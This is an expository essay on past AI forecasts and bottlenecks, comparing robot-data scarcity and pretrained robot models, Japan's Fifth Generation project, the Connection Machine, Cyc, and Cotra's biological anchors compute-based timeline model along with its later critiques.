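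He wrote that at current rates, collecting enough data for a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years. He meant this to show the size of the gap, since he expected collection to speed up. If the total doubled every year, one year of data would grow to 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. He proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they work. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages, which is about seven seconds of data per package. However, these recordings show only a few kinds of task.

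The largest efforts to collect robot data differ greatly in size. Fifty people recorded DROID, a 2024 collection, at several universities over a year. AgiBot World comes from a Chinese robot manufacturer. Two American start-ups, Physical Intelligence and Generalist AI, collected the data for the models π0 and GEN-0, respectively.

| Collection | Date | Hours of data | Years of continuous recording |
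|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 2024 | 350 | 0.04 |
| π0 | 2024 | About 10,000 | 1.1 |
| AgiBot World | 2025 | About 3,000 | 0.3 |
| Ambi Robotics | 2025 | About 190,000 | 22 |
| GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |

Generalist AI announced GEN-0 less than three months after Goldberg's article appeared, and said it was adding 10,000 hours of data a week. That is about 59 years of data a year, and at that rate closing the gap would still take about 1,700 years.

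#### The debate over scale

Six roboticists debated whether data would solve robotics at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the arguments in *Data will solve robotics and automation*. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued that data would solve robotics. Tedrake's group had trained a two-armed robot to core and slice apples. As the group added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers had previously programmed by hand.

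Aude Billard replied that robotics differs from language because real data is scarce and tasks vary without limit. Leslie Kaelbling argued that robots without mathematical models might work until they suddenly failed, which matters when safety is at stake. Tedrake himself thought that applying language models directly to robots would not be enough, because robots also need to learn from force and touch.

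In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence soon managed both with cameras alone, after people had demonstrated each task hundreds of times. That gave him reason to take the data side more seriously. Hundreds of demonstrations are very little data compared with 100,000 years of text.

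### What pretraining contributed to robots

Part of the explanation is that the robots' networks started from pretrained models. Kai Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes the first attempts to use language models in robots. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a job into steps, such as fetching a rag before wiping up a spill, but relied on separate software to move the robot. A year later, Google's RT-2 controlled the movements as well. Its developers took a model trained on text and images from the web and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so that it produced numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. Researchers call this kind of model a vision-language-action model.

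The RT-2 paper also measured how much pretraining helped. A network with 5 billion weights, trained on the robot demonstrations alone, succeeded in 9 per cent of tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. With web pretraining, a network of the same size succeeded in 44 per cent, and one with 55 billion weights in 63 per cent. All three networks used the same robot data, so pretraining had substituted for robot experience.

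The team reported, however, that the robot had not learned any new movements from web data. It could identify an object it had never handled, because it had learned from the web what the object looked like, but it could only move in ways that resembled the demonstrations.

### The results of late 2026

Google DeepMind released a much later model of this kind in November 2026, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's most capable. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), it improved on its predecessor by 30 to 100 per cent, depending on the type of task, in a test of more than 200 tasks. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) reports larger gains on some individual tasks: success rose from 0 to 93 per cent at closing a toolbox, from 29 to 75 per cent at taking down a hanging mug, and from 0 to 52 per cent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

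The best-known result comes from two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed them. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or whether the robot kept up with the line. If the figure applies to single brackets, a container that needs ten would be filled correctly only about two thirds of the time. The chief executive of Apptronik, the robot's manufacturer, said that the robot had improved markedly after a few more weeks of training and that it performed almost as well when it moved to the real line (quoted by 凤凰网科技).

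This result supports a weaker version of the shortage claim. A pretrained model plus a few weeks of training was enough for one repetitive job in a fixed place, with far less than 100,000 years of robot data. But Google had robot data to train on, so the result doesn't show what a pretrained model can do without robot data.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes an experiment in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

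OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Most successes came on tasks where the hard part was working out what to do, and most failures on tasks that required grasping awkward or soft objects.

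Simulation is easier than reality for some tasks, but tests on real robots show a similar rise. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the company XDOF had models control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 trials of each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 per cent of trials, compared with 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

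### How far pretrained models replaced the missing data

By November 2026, two general language models led an index of robot-control tests, ahead of every model designed for robots. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published by Playground, the company that compiles the index, doubts that general ability explains this. Language models usually control robots by writing code, and their ratings used to follow their scores on coding tests closely. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above that trend, so its odds of outscoring a rival are about nine times what its coding skill would predict. Playground suspects that developers have begun to train their models specifically for robots. If so, some of the gains that seem to show general training replacing robot data come from robot data that nobody outside the companies can count.

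The way a model connects to the robot also matters. In tests from before the release of GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled the robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. Such a controller can learn to walk in simulation, where data is plentiful. According to Kai Williams, GPT-6 Astra went further and set the exact positions of a gripper, but it paused for seconds at a time to reason and was far too large to run on board a robot.

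Using a pretrained model in place of robot data therefore takes time and computing. Playground reports that in one set of real-robot tests, the best language model fully finished one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. Most of that time and money went to failed attempts, since a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12. The company calculates that the best model would finish nine in ten within a year if progress continues at the pace since September, but only about a quarter at the pace of the previous two years.

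Goldberg's comparison was right about how much robot data existed, but a poor guide to how much a robot would need. Measuring the gap in years of data assumes that a robot must learn everything from robot data, including what a mug looks like and that dirty dishes go in a dishwasher. Pretrained models supplied most of that knowledge. They have supplied much less skill in handling objects, which Goldberg regarded as the biggest obstacle.

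Goldberg's 2025 predictions have had mixed results so far. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said that no robot could change a light bulb. Gemini Robotics 2, the predecessor of the November 2026 model, unscrewed a bulb in 92 per cent of trials and installed one in 36 per cent, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. He also said that humanoids able to perform surgery or work as butlers would not arrive within two, five or even ten years. The ten-year period runs until 2035.

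## Inputs supplied without the expected result: the Fifth Generation project and Cyc

In the 1980s, two large AI projects supplied much of the input their leaders thought was missing, but the promised results did not follow. Japan's Fifth Generation project built parallel computers for logical reasoning, and Cyc, an American project, had people enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

### Japan's inference machines

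In 1982 the Japanese government set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the Fifth Generation project. ICOT's statement *Aim of the Project* makes logical inference over stored knowledge the core of future computing and proposes combining logic programming with parallel processing. In logic programming, people write facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions, and the computer works out what follows from them.

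Suppose a program contains the facts that Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Carl's parent. It also has a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. To confirm that Ann is Carl's grandparent, the computer applies the rule once and matches two facts, which makes three logical inferences. ICOT aimed for 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second, when computers at the time managed 10,000 to 100,000.

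The Fifth Generation project had an investment of ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and a staff of around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). Eight companies and a government laboratory took part. In 1986 the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, told a reporter, "We may fail" (*A byte closer to 'thinking' computer*, The Christian Science Monitor).

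ICOT first built single-processor machines, called PSI, and then several parallel ones, called PIM.

| Machine | Year | Processors | Inferences a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 1984 | 1 | About 30,000 |
| PSI-II | About 1987 | 1 | More than 300,000 |
| Multi-PSI | 1988 | 64 | Several million |
| PIM | 1992 | Up to 512 | About 150 million |

The hardware forecast was roughly right, since the machines reached the lower end of the target range about a year behind the ten-year schedule. An evaluator's *Evaluation Report* credits parallel processing for this and notes that in several cases speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors. The evaluator was also impressed by how much software ICOT had written in KL1, its parallel logic language, in about two and a half years.

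### Why faster inference was not enough

The original plan had promised much more than fast machines, including a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 per cent accuracy. ICOT soon narrowed its aims to the computers and their basic software, so judging its engineers by the early promises is a little unfair, but those promises were the reason for wanting the computers. ICOT wrote programs for legal reasoning, protein analysis, circuit layout and the game of Go, but these remained demonstrations.

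One reason is that extra speed does little for a program that doesn't know which rules to try. If ten rules apply at every step, there are 10,000 chains of reasoning four steps long and 100 million chains eight steps long. The first PSI could examine all the four-step chains in a second, and the PIM could examine all the eight-step ones in the same time. So a machine 5,000 times as fast could look only twice as far ahead. To go further, a program needs knowledge about which chains are worth following, and a translation program also needs rules about words and the world, all of which people had to write.

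The need to run in parallel also made KL1 less convenient. Prolog, the best-known logic language, automatically goes back and tries another rule when one fails. KL1's designers dropped this feature because it was hard to coordinate across many processors, so programmers had to write such searches themselves. Customers mostly used other languages, and the Japanese computer makers lost interest.

The machines did best on tasks that required only logical search. ICOT's theorem prover, MGTP, settled some open questions about quasigroups, multiplication tables in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. Programs on ordinary workstations soon solved such problems too.

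Workstations caught up because their makers sold them in large numbers and could afford to redesign the chips often. From the mid-1980s, mainstream microprocessors became about 50 per cent faster each year. At that pace, a special-purpose chip with a tenfold lead loses it in less than six years. The largest PIM models had 256 or 512 processors, which averaged roughly 300,000 to 600,000 inferences a second each. By the early 1990s, an ordinary workstation with a good Prolog compiler could perform about as many. ICOT's researchers later wrote a program that translated KL1 into C so that KL1 programs could run on other people's computers.

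### The Connection Machine

In the United States, Danny Hillis designed another parallel computer for AI, the Connection Machine. His company, Thinking Machines, founded in 1983, built it with up to 65,536 very simple processors. In Web of Stories' *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong*, an interview recorded in 2016, Hillis says that people did use it for neural networks, but that it was too slow to make them work. He says he was off "by a factor of a thousand, maybe a million". Customers used the machine to look for oil and design aircraft instead.

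Both of his factors are plausible. A later model, the CM-2, could sustain about 2.5 billion FLOP/s, so training AlexNet on it would have taken about six years. Krizhevsky's two graphics cards took less than six days, which makes them about 400 times as fast. They cost about $1,000, compared with several million dollars for a full CM-2, so they provided more than a million times as much speed per dollar.

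Others had doubted the machine because of Amdahl's law. If 5 per cent of a program's work must happen in sequence, adding processors can never make the program more than 20 times as fast, because that 5 per cent takes as long as before. Hillis found that this argument assumed a problem of fixed size. Customers with bigger machines worked on bigger problems, and most of the additional work could run in parallel. Neural networks behave the same way when they have more data. The sceptics were therefore wrong about the design, although Hillis had also misjudged how much computing power neural networks needed.

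### How Cyc stores and uses an assertion

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, thought AI lacked knowledge. His earlier programs, which searched for new mathematical ideas and rules of thumb, had made interesting discoveries and then stalled. In 1984 he started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium that American companies had formed partly in response to the Fifth Generation project. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that the field already understood representation and inference well enough, but that nobody had yet done the work of entering the knowledge.

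Cyc's developers wanted it to contain the facts in an encyclopedia and, above all, the facts its writers assume every reader knows. One of their examples was a pair of sentences: Napoleon died on St Helena, and Wellington was saddened. To understand them, a reader must know that Wellington was still alive, that news of famous people travels, and that people react only to events they have heard about.

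Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives a simpler piece of common sense, that you have to be awake to eat. In simplified notation, Cyc could store it like this:

```
(implies
  (and (isa ?E Eating) (performedBy ?E ?P))
  (awakeDuring ?P ?E))
```

The words with question marks are variables. The rule means that if E is an act of eating and P performs it, then P is awake during E. Suppose Cyc also has stored that Dinner47 is a dinner, that Fred performed it, and that every dinner is an act of eating. When someone asks whether Fred was awake during Dinner47, Cyc looks for a rule which concludes that someone was awake during something, and replaces the variables with Fred and Dinner47. It then checks the rule's two conditions. The first follows because Dinner47 is a dinner, and the second is a stored fact. Cyc answers yes and can list every statement it used.

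Most assertions are true only by default. People do not usually eat while asleep, for example, but a patient may receive food through a tube. Cyc therefore assigns each assertion to one or more contexts and weighs arguments for and against a conclusion. Early versions of Cyc stored knowledge as forms with slots to fill in, but these were awkward for statements such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", so the team moved to a more expressive logical language.

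That language made general reasoning slow. Lenat's team gave up the guarantee that Cyc would find every valid conclusion, and wrote special programs for common kinds of inference. Cyc had two of these in 1986 and eventually more than 1,100. In 2010 the team switched off the most general reasoning program because Cyc ran faster without it. This casts doubt on ICOT's approach, since speeding up one general kind of inference may be less useful than choosing the right specialized method for each problem.

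### Lenat's forecasts

Lenat compared Cyc to a pump that needs priming. People would enter knowledge by hand until the program had enough of it to read, and it would then learn mostly by itself. His forecasts are unusually easy to check because he gave amounts and dates.

| When | Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles in about 150 person-years, within roughly a decade | The team turned from the articles to the common sense behind them |
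| 1986 | At least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, probably twice that | About 24 million rules and assertions and 2,000 person-years by 2017 |
| 1991 | About 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, after which reading would be the easier way to add more | About 1 million axioms by 1995 |
| 1995 | High hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years | People still checked every new axiom by hand in 2023 |
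| 2001 | 100 million assertions, as many as a typical person knows, by 2007 | About 15 million by 2015 |

By 1995 the Cyc team had put in a person-century of work and entered about a million axioms using 100,000 concepts. Lenat wrote that year that the original goal had been a million, which was meant to be enough for Cyc to start learning from text in the mid-1990s. The project reached that goal roughly on time, but Cyc did not start reading by itself. It still did not do so after passing the 1991 forecast of 10 million. In a history of the project quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Yuxi Liu puts the total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and concludes that Cyc failed.

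The number of assertions is a poor measure of knowledge, as Lenat explained. Cyc represented about a thousand occupations. A single assertion that people in one occupation rarely belong to another, unless one occupation is a special case of the other, replaced about a million statements such as "Surgeons are rarely masons." A team could therefore add many assertions without making the program more capable, or improve the program while the count fell.

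The speed of entry is more informative, because each new assertion should need much less human work once Cyc knows enough to help acquire more knowledge. Up to 1995 the team entered about 10,000 axioms per person-year. If Liu's totals are right, the average after that was about 15,000. Entry seems to have become much faster after 2015, but by then Cyc's owner, Cycorp, was concentrating on commercial work. Turning a customer's written rules into logic is probably easier than working out what everybody knows about statues or peanut butter.

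Cyc continued to have trouble reading English. By about 2000 it could turn its logical statements into stiff but correct English, but turning ordinary English into logic was much harder. In a 2006 test of one method, only about half the resulting logical sentences were correct. Lenat had expected a large store of common sense to solve this problem. His 1995 article gave pairs of sentences such as "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and the same sentence with "advocated" instead of "feared". He wrote that statistics could not settle who "they" were, although anyone who knew a few things about police and demonstrators could do so easily.

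Lenat was wrong about statistics, because by 2020 language models trained on ordinary text, with some extra training on similar questions, could answer about 90 per cent of a standard set of such puzzles correctly. Cycorp never published a score for Cyc. Lenat may still have been right that the task requires a great deal of knowledge, since the models that succeeded were trained on far more text than earlier ones. At about ten words each, Cyc's 30 million assertions would amount to about 300 million words, thousands of times less than the text used to train Chinchilla.

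### What Cyc was good for

Cyc did find paying users. *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) described a system that helped doctors at the Cleveland Clinic find patients for studies. By then, Lenat considered Cyc's general knowledge largely complete. A doctor could ask for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation, and Cyc was meant to explain the reasoning behind each match. Lenat later said that the project had needed about 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in the system. If so, the general knowledge was useful. But doctors had to choose among Cyc's interpretations of what they typed, so it could not reliably understand free text on its own. Many companies also sell database search software, and no published comparison shows how much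 Cyc's common-sense knowledge added.

Some of Cyc's admirers defend its aim more than its results. Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, wrote in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that he agreed AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge, though he never managed to use Cyc. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote Lenat's last paper with him, doesn't expect Cyc to replace language models, but he argues in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done". Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, also think the field needs a broad store of such knowledge. At least two of them, Michael Witbrock and Blake Shepard, had worked on Cyc.

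A stronger defence is that no other system has matched Cyc at explicit reasoning about everyday life, in which every step can be inspected. This may be true but is hard to test. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both sympathetic to the approach, noted in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Language models that write proofs for Lean now produce explicit, checkable reasoning in mathematics far beyond anything Cyc is known to have done. Everyday knowledge has no checker like Lean, because people disagree about the rules and most rules have exceptions.

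### Three ways to fail

A project can supply the wrong input, too little of the right input, or the right input with a method that can't make good use of it. The Connection Machine is the clearest case of too little. Neural networks needed parallel arithmetic and succeeded when much more of it became available. ICOT mainly supplied the wrong input, because slow inference was not what kept computers from translating Japanese. Cyc is best described as the right input with the wrong method. Programs needed broad knowledge, but writing it down as logic was slow, and the result did not enable Cyc to read.

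These labels depend on how one describes the input. If ICOT's input was parallel processing, ICOT was right about its importance but wrong to use it for logic programming. Cyc might also have had too little knowledge, as Lenat's rising estimates of how much it needed imply, though a supporter could give that explanation for any failure.

Because people wrote ICOT's programs by hand, an observer could have tested the diagnosis early with McCarthy's slow run. In 12 hours, the first PSI could do about 1.3 billion inferences, as many as the PIM would do in nine seconds. If speed was the main problem, a translation program left running overnight in 1984 should have produced a few good sentences. ICOT's supporters could reply that even the PIM was too slow. At 1,000 ordinary instructions per inference, the most the plan assumed, it did the equivalent of 150 billion instructions a second, less than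 a sixth of Moravec's 1976 estimate for human-level intelligence. But making up that difference would only have required a run about seven times longer. As in 1976, the test would not have addressed Moravec's point about finding better programs.

Hillis's shortage of computing power was harder to recognise in the 1980s. A researcher could have trained networks of several sizes on a Connection Machine and checked whether the larger ones made fewer errors. A steady improvement would have suggested that more computing power was worth having. It would not have shown whether the machine was ten times too slow or a million times too slow, so an investor could not have told from it whether to expect a wait of a few years or a few decades.

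Lenat and colleagues wrote down good tests for Cyc. In 1985 each new encyclopedia article required dozens of new common-sense concepts. They expected this to fall to about one new concept for every ten articles after the first few thousand, and said that a failure to converge would be "an interesting finding about common sense". They also planned to encode one example of each of about 400 kinds of article, and wrote that if this was not within reach after a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project". These tests became hard to apply when the team stopped working through the encyclopedia, and no public test replaced them.

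A simple replacement would have been to set aside a few hundred ordinary sentences and count how many Cyc translated correctly into logic with a quarter, a half and all of its knowledge. A score that rose as knowledge was added would have suggested that Cyc needed more of it, while a flat score would have suggested a problem with the method. Cycorp could have run this test at any time in the 1990s, but outsiders could not until 2006, when the company offered researchers a version containing much of the knowledge base.

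## A forecast built on computing power: the biological anchors model

Lenat counted Cyc's assertions, but the count turned out to be a poor measure of what the program could do. By 2020 forecasters had a better measure, the FLOP used to train a model, which scaling laws linked to performance. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used FLOP to estimate when developers would be able to train a "transformative" AI model. She called a model transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

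Moravec's forecasts covered the computing power needed to run a mind but not the compute needed to train one. Cotra estimated how much compute training would take with 2020 methods, and then when a developer could afford it.

### Estimating the requirement from biology

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra had no direct measurement to use. She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it, an amount that depends on where one starts counting.

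Counting the brain's computation from birth gives the lowest figure. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a person reaches the age of 32 after about a billion seconds, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Two years after her estimate, DeepMind used more than half that much to train Chinchilla. Cotra multiplied the figure by about 1,000, partly because neural networks learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, had trained on roughly 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. She also lowered the probability of any amount of computation that companies could already afford, since one of them would probably have trained such a model already if that much were enough. These adjustments brought the median to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

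Counting from the first nervous systems gives the highest figure. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP/s, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Evolution has had about 10¹⁶ seconds since then:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The other four comparisons start from the speed of the brain and estimate how much training a neural network of similar power would need:

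training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points

Cotra assumed that the AI model would run on about 10¹⁶ operations per second of experience, meaning the amount of data a person takes in during one second. This is ten times her estimate for the brain, because she expected human designs to be less efficient than natural ones. Based on existing networks, a model of that power would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights. Her results imply that training it would take roughly 10¹⁴ data points.

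Cotra was least sure of the second number, which she called the effective horizon. It measures how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. One word can be enough if the task is to predict the next word. If the model has to learn how to pick up new skills over many months, each data point might be months long. With a horizon of 30,000 seconds, or about eight hours, the formula gives:

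10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁴) × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

Cotra used three horizon ranges and gave each a probability. She also included a version in which the AI model has only as many weights as the human genome has bytes, so it needs much less data. The table combines her probabilities with the medians from Epoch AI's summary of the biological anchors model.

| Comparison | Median training compute | Probability |
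|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of up to 17 minutes | 10³² FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ FLOP | 15% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | Not estimated | 10% |

The three comparisons that require the least computing power have a combined probability of 35 per cent, and adding the next one brings the total to 65 per cent. The median therefore lies near the eight-hour horizon, at around 10³⁵ FLOP. That is about a trillion times the 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020.

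### Estimating when developers could pay for it

Three trends would close the gap. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She expected spending on the largest training runs to rise sharply until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years.

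Multiplying physical compute by the gain from better algorithms gives effective compute. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, as yearly factors for price, spending and algorithms, give:

1.32 × 1.41 × 1.32 = 2.46

So effective compute would grow about two and a half times a year. Combining these trends with the distribution of requirements gave a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and about 78 per cent by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the estimates were still changing. By August 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

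### The report card

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in a later version of the model with Epoch AI's measurements. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander applied the comparison to Cotra's original model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He concluded that she had been close on spending and chip prices, and so had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She had left out the growing length of training runs. Her large error was in algorithms, which by Epoch's estimate improved by a factor of 3.0 a year instead of the 1.3 she had forecast. Alexander estimated that effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with a forecast of 3.6.

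The time needed to cross twelve orders of magnitude is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth:

at 3.6 times a year: 12 / 0.556 = 21.6 years

at 10.7 times a year: 12 / 1.029 = 11.7 years

Starting from 2020, the slower rate, 3.6 times a year, gives 2042 and the faster one gives 2032. But the model's median was 2052, which cannot have come from either rate. The 3.6 figure may describe only the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to rise quickly. It may also be a mistake, because Alexander's review gives the same figure for the actual growth of physical compute alone. At two and a half times a year, the rate her later assumptions imply, the crossing takes about 30 years and ends in 2050.

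The share of the error attributed to algorithms depends on the baseline. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference between 3.6 and 10.7, but a little under 60 per cent of the difference between 2.5 and 10.7. Most of the rest comes from spending, which Cotra predicted well up to 2025 but expected to slow afterwards.

The growth rate also determines how much the biological comparisons matter. This table starts from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and leaves out Cotra's limits on how far prices and algorithms could improve.

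| Comparison | Year reached at 2.5 times a year | Year reached at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 2033 | 2025 |
| Horizon of up to 17 minutes | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2045 | 2030 |
| Horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 2049 | 2031 |
| Horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 2055 | 2034 |
| All of evolution | 2065 | 2037 |

The highest computing requirement is thirteen orders of magnitude above the lowest. That uncertainty spreads the dates over more than thirty years at the slower growth rate, but over only about twelve at the faster one. Cotra put most of her effort into estimating the requirement and the least into algorithmic progress, and an error in the growth rate moved nearly all the dates by more than a decade.

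By this calculation, effective compute passed the level set by the lifetime comparison in 2025. AI had not changed the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution by late 2026, so Cotra was probably right to give that comparison a low probability, although an invention's economic effects can take years to appear.

### Why the rate for algorithms was too low

Cotra based her rate mainly on an OpenAI experiment, published by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown in 2020, on matching AlexNet's 2012 accuracy with less compute. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach that accuracy, so efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year over seven years.

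Cotra then lowered the rate from 1.7 to 1.3. She reasoned that researchers had been able to work directly on standard image tests, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her adjustment accounts for about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest is the difference between the AlexNet result and Epoch's 3.0.

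By 2019 AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target. According to Alexander's review, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard targets. A network can reach an easy target with little compute, so a measurement based on one leaves out most of the benefit of ideas such as the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale.

Some evidence of faster progress already existed in 2020. Hernandez and Brown also reported a 61-fold gain in translation between 2014 and 2017, or nearly fourfold a year. A cautious forecaster could reasonably have discounted this single comparison, which included the arrival of the Transformer, but it showed that the rate might be much higher for language than for images.

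Cotra acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". The blogger Nostalgebraist highlighted the admission and argued that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, pointed out that the model used single values for the rates of improvement in prices and algorithms. A range of values would have given more weight to early dates.

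The 3.0 on the report card is also uncertain. It is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate, and their interval corresponds to 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. With physical compute growing 3.6 times a year, the twelve orders of magnitude would take about 15 years at the low end of that range and about nine at the high end. Even 1.8 times a year is much faster than Cotra assumed.

### Yudkowsky's objection

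Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, thought that more accurate growth rates could not fix the method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that the compute AI needs depends on how people build it, which nobody yet knew. In his view, evolution and engineers work so differently that the compute used by one is no guide to what the other needs. He also expected new methods that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. If existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, he thought, researchers would probably find better ones first.

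Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism concerned assumptions Cotra had not made. His *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* explained why he valued the method despite agreeing with many of its critics. Training one enormous model with the methods of 2020 is a brute-force approach. If it would work by a certain date, AI should arrive by then, and a more efficient method would only make it arrive sooner.

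Treating the model's date as an upper bound makes the biological comparisons easier to defend but the forecast less useful. An early arrival wouldn't show that the bound was wrong, and a reader deciding whether to prepare for 2030 or 2045 learns little from a bound at 2050. Cotra also published probabilities of arrival by particular years, including 10 per cent by 2031, and these can be scored against what happens.

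In 2026 Alexander gave a different answer, based on what had happened since. Progress had been smooth and measurable, the scaling laws had mostly held, and no new method had replaced the training of large neural networks. He saw only one interruption after Cotra's report, in 2024, when developers began letting models use much more compute when answering a question. He thought this was too small to be the kind of change Yudkowsky had expected. He conceded that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI before 2050.

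One respondent that month also thought Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but argued that the change of 2024 was just what Yudkowsky had meant, because it let models improve without the usual increase in training compute, which Cotra's model depends on. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. A commenter answered that the gain was limited, since longer and longer answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

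The main objection in the reply was that the required compute was still a guess. Combining rough estimates works when each is nearly right. If five numbers are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, their product will typically be wrong by a factor of less than five. But combining estimates doesn't help if one of them is irrelevant to the question. The author's example was the number of nematodes alive in the past, which has no clear bearing on how hard it is to build a mind. Alexander had argued that the extreme comparisons cancel out, and that removing all but the most plausible one hardly changes the date. This shows that the nematodes had little effect on the median, but not that the remaining comparison is right.

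### Whether the requirement was wrong too

The best evidence for this complaint comes from Crox's own calculation. He used Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of Cotra's model, which added the possibility that AI systems would take over part of AI research and so speed up progress in chips and algorithms. According to Alexander's review, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and putting Epoch's growth figures into Davidson's model brings it to about 2030.

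Crox changed two inputs. The version of the model he used originally gave about 2040 for full automation of the economy. Using Epoch's growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034. Cutting the required compute from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP alone moved it to 2032, so the lower requirement mattered at least as much as faster growth. Together the changes gave late 2028, and he settled on an average of 2030 after allowing for slower growth and other scenarios.

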